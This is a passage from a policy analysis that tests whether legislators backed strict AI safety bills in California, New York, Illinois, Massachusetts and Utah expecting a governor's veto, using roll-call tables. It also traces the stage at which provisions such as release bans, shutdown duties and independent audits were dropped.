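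The late votes support this second explanation. They could not change the result, so they served almost entirely to put a legislator's position on record, yet SB 1047 gained as many late noes as late ayes. If supporting the bill had been an easy way to look good, more of the late votes should have been ayes. When the Assembly voted on SB 53 a year later, all fourteen late votes were ayes.

### The same members a year later

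By September 2025, members had good reason to expect Newsom to sign SB 53. The brake hypothesis predicts that some members who had voted for SB 1047 would now withhold their support, as the six senators did in 2017. The names in the 2024 roll call and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) show that 56 members were in office for both votes.

| Vote on SB 1047 (2024) | Aye on SB 53 (2025) | No on SB 53 | Not voting on SB 53 | Total |
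|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aye | 32 | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| No | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Not voting | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | **41** | **2** | **13** | **56** |

Nobody who voted for SB 1047 voted against SB 53. The three who did not vote the second time were all Democrats: Jesse Gabriel, Tina McKinnor and James Ramos. Gabriel and Ramos voted on the bills just before and just after SB 53, so they were probably present. McKinnor voted on neither of those bills and may have been off the floor.

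If supporters had dropped out at the same rate as in the Senate's health-care votes, about four of the 35 would have. Two or three did, so the roll calls don't rule out a small effect from expecting the governor to act as a brake. But they provide no evidence that the majority for SB 1047 depended on an expected veto.

Nine members moved the other way, from opposing SB 1047 or not voting on it to supporting SB 53. Democrats Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia and Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez had voted no in 2024. Democrats Tasha Boerner, Stephanie Nguyen, Ortega and Sharon Quirk-Silva had not voted. Irwin and Dixon sat on the privacy committee, which had examined SB 53 in detail, so they presumably knew how it differed from SB 1047.

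New members also helped SB 53. It won eleven more ayes than SB 1047, and returning members account for six of them. The other five came from turnover, because thirteen supporters of SB 1047 had left the Assembly and eighteen newcomers voted for SB 53.

### Why the comparison is only a rough test

A member who voted for SB 1047 only because they expected a veto could still have voted for SB 53, which was much milder. Suppose the member in the example would lose 2 instead of 5 if the bill became law. Even with a 0.9 chance of a signature, the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than the benefit of 2, so the member votes yes. This member would appear in the roll calls as one of the 32 consistent supporters.

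Industry opposition was also weaker in 2025, which made a yes vote less risky whatever the governor did. Thirteen supporters had left by then, including both Republican supporters, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, so their votes can't be compared.

A better test would keep a bill's text the same while the governor's intentions changed, as they did between the Senate's two health-care votes. California may come close to this in 2027. Governor-elect Becerra has said he wants real shutdown authority over AI systems, so legislators who vote for it will have to assume it will become law. If some members who supported SB 1047 then declined to vote for it, that would strengthen the case that legislators vote for strict bills because they expect the governor to hold them back.

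### What legislators and sponsors said and did

Legislators would rarely admit to voting for a bill in the hope of a veto, so public statements can't settle the question. Those who explained their votes on SB 1047 gave ordinary reasons. Mathis told the Assembly, "You have to put guardrails," according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). He and Waldron, who both voted against most of their party, left the Assembly later that year. They had less to gain than most members from a popular vote, so their votes look sincere.

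Senator Wiener tried to persuade people that the law would do little harm once in force. He called the warning that companies would leave California "tired". According to CalMatters, he also argued that similar predictions about the state's 2018 data privacy and net neutrality laws had not come true. He would have needed this argument less if his colleagues had been counting on a veto.

Irwin advised Wiener to make sure Newsom could support SB 53, an example of anticipated reaction. She had voted against SB 1047, so she had not backed that strict bill while hoping for a veto.

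The brake hypothesis also suggests that a bill's backers might not try very hard to get it signed. Wiener and Bores clearly did try, but sponsors are the people most likely to believe in a bill, so their efforts are weak evidence of whether the other 118 Assembly members who voted for RAISE wanted it signed.

The behaviour of rank-and-file members after a veto would be more informative. The hypothesis predicts that they won't try to override it, and they didn't try to override Newsom's veto of SB 1047. But California's legislators don't override vetoes even of bills they presumably care about.

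### Other reasons to vote yes

The simplest alternative explanation is that most members thought the bills were good policy. Voters told pollsters that they wanted AI safety rules, well-known researchers supported SB 1047, and the duties applied to only a few large companies. Sincere support would also explain why nearly all of the returning members who had supported SB 1047 voted for SB 53, though members can vote consistently for other reasons.

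One alternative explanation is loyalty to party leaders. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas voted for both bills, as did Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee that had cut them back. A Democrat with no strong view could follow them and assume that they had checked the details. This would produce a large majority even if legislators didn't consider what the governor would do.

Leaders' influence has limits. On the night the Assembly passed SB 53, it rejected another technology bill, SB 295, on the use of algorithms to set prices. Only 13 members voted yes, 24 voted no and the rest did not vote. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a senior Democrat, presented both bills, and Speaker Rivas voted for SB 295. Members were evidently willing to go against them both when they disliked a bill.

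Public inattention is another problem for the hypothesis. Steven Rogers, in *Accountability in State Legislatures* (2023), found that legislators' own records have little effect on whether voters re-elect them, and that opinions of national politics matter much more. If so, voters do little to reward or punish a legislator for a vote on an AI bill. The benefit *b* then has to come mainly from activists, donors, colleagues and journalists, who do follow such votes.

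A member who has barely read a bill may also not realise that it is strict, and so may not worry about it becoming law. The brake hypothesis applies only if a member notices that a bill might do harm, worries about being blamed for the harm, and decides that the governor will probably prevent it. That is a lot of thought to give one of the hundreds of bills that reach the floor each year.

### How well the hypothesis fits each bill

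The expectation of a veto probably explains few of the votes for SB 1047. The chance of a veto was high enough to reassure some members, and two or three of the bill's supporters did not support the milder bill that came later. But the outcome was uncertain, a large group of Democrats did not vote for SB 1047 even though the prospect of a veto should have made doing so low-risk, and support did not grow as a veto looked more likely. Cameron's theory of bargaining fits the bill's history better. The bill's supporters asked for more than the governor would accept, learned this from the veto, and settled for less.

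There is even less reason to apply the hypothesis to SB 53, which fits anticipated reaction better. Wiener had negotiated the final text with Newsom's administration, so a member who feared the bill could not rely on the governor to stop it.

The RAISE Act is the hardest case because chapter amendments are routine in New York, so members can feel safe even if they are sure that a bill will become law in some form. Suppose the strict text would do a member 5 units of harm and a rewritten one only 1, and the strict text has a one in five chance of surviving. The expected harm is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 units, so a member whose benefit is 2 units would vote yes. If the strict text were certain to survive, the harm would be 5 units and the same member would vote no.

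New York's senators later voted for the rewrite. They may have counted on a milder law from the start, but they also had an agreement with Hochul to keep. Nobody mentioned the deployment ban when the Senate first voted on RAISE, so it seems more likely that many senators gave the ban little thought than that they noticed it and trusted Hochul to remove it.

The two explanations can overlap. A senator who knows that the governor's lawyers will review a bill line by line has less reason to do so before voting. The prospect of a rewrite may well have made it easier to pass RAISE by such a wide margin, even if members didn't oppose the ban and only left the details to someone else.

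Illinois legislators could also have hoped that Governor Pritzker would hold SB 315 back, because he could have returned it with recommended changes. But the bill mostly extended rules that large developers already faced, so members had little to lose by voting for it, and even a slight benefit would justify a yes vote whatever Pritzker did.

Seventeen senators co-sponsored SB 315 only after both chambers had passed it, which is better evidence than the vote itself that they wanted it to become law. A senator privately hoping for a veto had no need to co-sponsor the bill, and doing so would have tied them more closely to the law if Pritzker signed it.

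## At which stage do the strictest provisions get lost?

Sponsors and committees removed most of the strict provisions before a governor acted. Across the four bills and a fifth bill from Massachusetts, they dropped ten such provisions, while Newsom and Hochul removed five. No bill lost one in a floor vote, the stage that produced the lopsided margins. But counting provisions by when they were removed understates the governors' influence, because Newsom's veto of SB 1047 affected what legislators proposed afterwards.

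### Six provisions in five bills

The table shows the stage at which each bill lost a provision. "Drafting" means the sponsor omitted a provision of an earlier bill from its successor. A dash means no known loss, usually because no version of the bill contained the provision.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Governor (veto) | Drafting | Governor (rewrite) | — | Committee |
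| Shutdown capability | Governor (veto) | Drafting | — | — | Committee |
| Independent audit | Governor (veto) | Second chamber | Sponsors, before the floor vote | Survived | Committee; restored on the Senate floor |
| Independent evaluation | — | — | — | — | Added on the Senate floor; undecided |
| Liability | Governor (veto) | Drafting | Sponsors, before the floor vote | — | — |
| Dedicated regulator | Second chamber | — | Added in the governor's rewrite | — | — |

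The two bills had different liability provisions. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages for harm, while an early text of RAISE would have let courts hold related companies jointly liable. The table leaves out provisions that were weakened but kept, such as RAISE's penalties, which Hochul cut by 90%.

Five of the fifteen losses came from governors, three from drafting, and three from the Massachusetts committee. RAISE's sponsors removed two provisions before the floor vote, and California bills lost two in the second chamber.

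New York's bill had already lost its audit requirement when legislators passed it on 12 June 2025, so the sponsors, not Hochul, removed the requirement. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* incorrectly describes it as one that legislators passed and later lost in negotiations.

The type of provision seems to matter at least as much as the stage. No release ban or shutdown duty has become lasting law in any of these states. Audits did better. Illinois kept its audit requirement even though the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. According to NYU Stern, the groups argued that the requirement was premature without certified auditors or agreed methods. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. An audit is easier for a developer to accept than a release ban because it never requires the company to withhold a product.

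A dedicated regulator is the exception among these provisions. Wiener gave one up in California to win support for SB 1047, but New York added one in the same rewrite that removed its bill's deployment ban.

### Massachusetts: weaker in committee, stronger on the floor

Senator Barry Finegold filed the first Massachusetts bill in January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Senate, 2025) follows the vetoed bill closely. It has the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a yearly outside investigation of whether the developer is complying.

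A legislative committee replaced this text in October. The redraft, which the Massachusetts Senate (2025) published under the same title, was filed nine days after Newsom signed SB 53 and copies much of that law, including California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, which it renames "MassCompute". Its list of developers' duties includes no release ban, shutdown capability or audit, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Neither chamber had voted on the stricter text, and Governor Maura Healey had not had to take a position on it.

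Senators later put the AI rules into a large economic development bill and made them stricter again. On 23 July 2026, Senator Rush offered a floor amendment that added a yearly audit and regular independent evaluations (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill just after midnight (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the version that passed included both requirements and describes the evaluations as a first for a US state.

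Under the amendment, a large developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, update it at least every 180 days, and hire an outside evaluator within 30 days of each report. Evaluations would take place at least every 120 days. The evaluator would have access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models. It would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, then publish a report that includes any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

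The main gap in the Illinois law is that a developer can pass its audit even if its own tests are too easy. The Massachusetts evaluations fill that gap because an evaluator could examine the model independently and report that it was dangerous. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

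The evaluations are still not a restraint provision, because the state could not use the findings to halt development. A developer could release a model after a damning report, but it would then have to defend that decision to customers, journalists and perhaps a court.

#### Objections to the evaluations

Large developers disagree about the evaluations. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while OpenAI prefers that states copy Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagrees with Anthropic.

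OpenAI argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators fear. The amendment only partly supports this argument, because it would not make developers wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. But repeated evaluations would take up staff time, and a company might choose to wait for a favourable report.

The trade groups' complaint about Illinois is more convincing here. The amendment gives the attorney general a year to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators, but evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027. The first evaluators would therefore probably start work before the standards were ready. Developers could also pay their evaluators at market rates if no other funding existed, although the payment could not depend on the results.

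#### The House and the conference committee

A similar proposal in the House, Representative Cusack's *Amendment #166 to H5562* (Massachusetts Legislature), would have required audits and evaluations from July 2027, with evaluations every 180 days. The House passed the economic development bill without any such clause. The vote was 148–2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). That margin is not evidence of support for or opposition to AI regulation, because representatives were voting on a $561 million package for industry, small businesses and housing.

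Three senators and three representatives have been negotiating a common version since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026) notes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that Finegold is one of them. The evaluations therefore have at least one committed defender in the talks. Cusack's longer interval and later start would be an obvious compromise.

The negotiators may also run out of time. Bills that don't reach Healey by 5 January 2027 expire. In November, the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish all thirteen outstanding bills (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). On 3 December it was still uncertain which of them would reach Healey (Lisinski, 2026, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*).

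Healey's view of the evaluations is unclear. Her original economic development proposal did not include the AI rules, and in September she called for federal regulation, as NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reported. A governor can want federal rules and still sign a state law, as Newsom did with SB 53. If the bill reaches her in the last days of the term, legislators will have almost no time to override a veto, which strengthens her position. But if the negotiators drop the evaluations, a strict provision will be lost before the bill reaches her.

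### Utah: a bill that leaders set aside

Utah's HB 286 was a disclosure bill by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican in a Republican-controlled legislature. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes thresholds close to SB 53's, with a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations and the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. Penalties could have reached $3 million, and whistleblowers could have sued.

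A Utah House committee voted 8–0 on 27 January 2026 to recommend HB 286, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February, the White House sent the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo opposing the bill. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026) calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda" and gives no further reason. The bill never received a floor vote.

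Accounts differ on how the bill died. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the memo arrived days before the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill (set it aside during floor business). But the list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates this step to 5 February, a week before the memo. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 3 March and formally killed it on 6 March. The bill never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate.

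The memo therefore can't have caused the House to set the bill aside, unless the administration had already objected in private. It may still be why leaders never brought the bill back, since a circled bill can return to the floor. In late February, Fiefia still hoped to talk with the White House, and Mintz (2026) described the bill as awaiting a final House vote.

House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that legislators needed more time. Cullimore objected that it regulated a widely applicable technology instead of a specific product. Newsom had similarly complained that SB 1047 ignored how companies would use a model. The same Utah leaders backed another of Fiefia's bills, on chatbots and children, so they did not object to AI rules in general.

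Public opinion does not explain the outcome well. In a January poll obtained by the Deseret News, more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of HB 286. Fiefia also defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the White House's opposition evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

Governor Spencer Cox might have been more willing to sign the bill than legislative leaders were to pass it. He said in February that regulation should be left to the states. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection in September. Both resemble parts of HB 286, but he was asking Congress for a national framework, which is easier than signing a state law that the president's staff has condemned.

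### Michigan and New York: bills without a floor vote to study

In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named Michigan's AI Transparency Act, SB 53 and RAISE the three most significant recent state bills of this kind. All three bills required major developers to publish safety and security protocols. By October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute listed only California, New York and Illinois as states with such laws.

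The Michigan House's opportunity to advance its own bills effectively ended in the first week of December, according to *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window* (Begay and Jackson, 2026). Unless representatives had sent HB 4668 to the Senate by then, it is very likely to die with the session.

In New York, Senator Gounardes's separate bill on outside verification had also not left its first committee by late July, so nobody had to vote against it and the governor didn't have to decide whether to veto it.

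### After the signature

A provision that survives the governor still has to take effect and be enforced. New York's final version and the Illinois disclosure statements don't start until January 2027, so any substantial enforcement record so far would have to come from California.

Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may not test SB 53, because states can often use older laws to sue companies for misleading the public.

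The California law is difficult to enforce because the attorney general needs to know what happened inside a company to show that it broke its own safety framework, and the law doesn't require an auditor to find out. New York's new office still has to hire people who can judge the disclosures it receives, and Illinois needs enough qualified auditors by 2028.

Federal law could remove much of what survived. President Trump's December 2025 order can't displace a state law without a court ruling, so legislation is the more serious threat. In the US House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states. According to Broadband Breakfast, one clause would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. All three state laws require risk disclosures and incident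 reports, and Illinois's also requires audits. The bill would leave state rules that protect minors in place.

The sponsors' intentions have become less clear since then. According to a summary that Trahan published on 19 November, the federal rules would be a minimum, and states could keep more protective laws. Illinois could then presumably keep its audits, which the original clause would not allow. That clause would probably also override Massachusetts's evaluations, if the state enacts them.

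State legislators of both parties have resisted preemption. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing another House proposal's three-year freeze on state AI laws. Congress has been slow to act either way. In September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

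An administration that wants fewer state rules can stop a bill early much more easily than it can displace a law. In Utah, the White House needed only a short memo to legislators of its own party and no legal defense. That approach would have had little chance in California, where defying Trump was popular with the majority party.

### Which stage removes the most?

Five of the fifteen losses happened at the governor's desk, more than at any other single stage. But four of those five came from one veto, Newsom's of SB 1047.

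Governors account for a larger share of the losses if each provision is counted by why it was dropped. Wiener left three provisions out of SB 53 because Newsom had rejected them a year earlier. If those are attributed to the governor, the governors' total rises to eight of fifteen. It seems too much to also attribute to Newsom the three that the Massachusetts committee dropped when it copied SB 53, which would make eleven. The committee may just have wanted a text that another state had tested and that companies could tolerate.

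The choice of bills biases the count in the opposite direction. Four of the five are in the table because they reached a governor, so none of them could have died earlier. Utah's bill died before reaching a governor, Michigan's probably will too, and many others have presumably failed with less attention. Committees and legislative leaders very likely stopped more of the frontier bills introduced than governors did.

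The early losses also count against the brake hypothesis. Legislators who relied on the governor to remove strict provisions would have had little reason to remove so many themselves. They could have sent RAISE to Hochul with its audits intact and let her take the blame for cutting them. The early cuts fit better with anticipated reaction, ordinary lobbying and legislators' own doubts. However, sponsors and committee chairs made most of them, so the cuts are weaker evidence about the many members who only voted on the floor.

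The largest gap in the evidence concerns provisions that nobody proposed. Twelve of the table's thirty cells contain only a dash. The three drafting losses are visible only because SB 53 can be compared with a predecessor. A sponsor who considered a cap on the size of training runs but dropped it before filing a bill would have left no amendment or vote to count. If that happens often, drafting may remove a larger number of strict provisions than all later stages combined.
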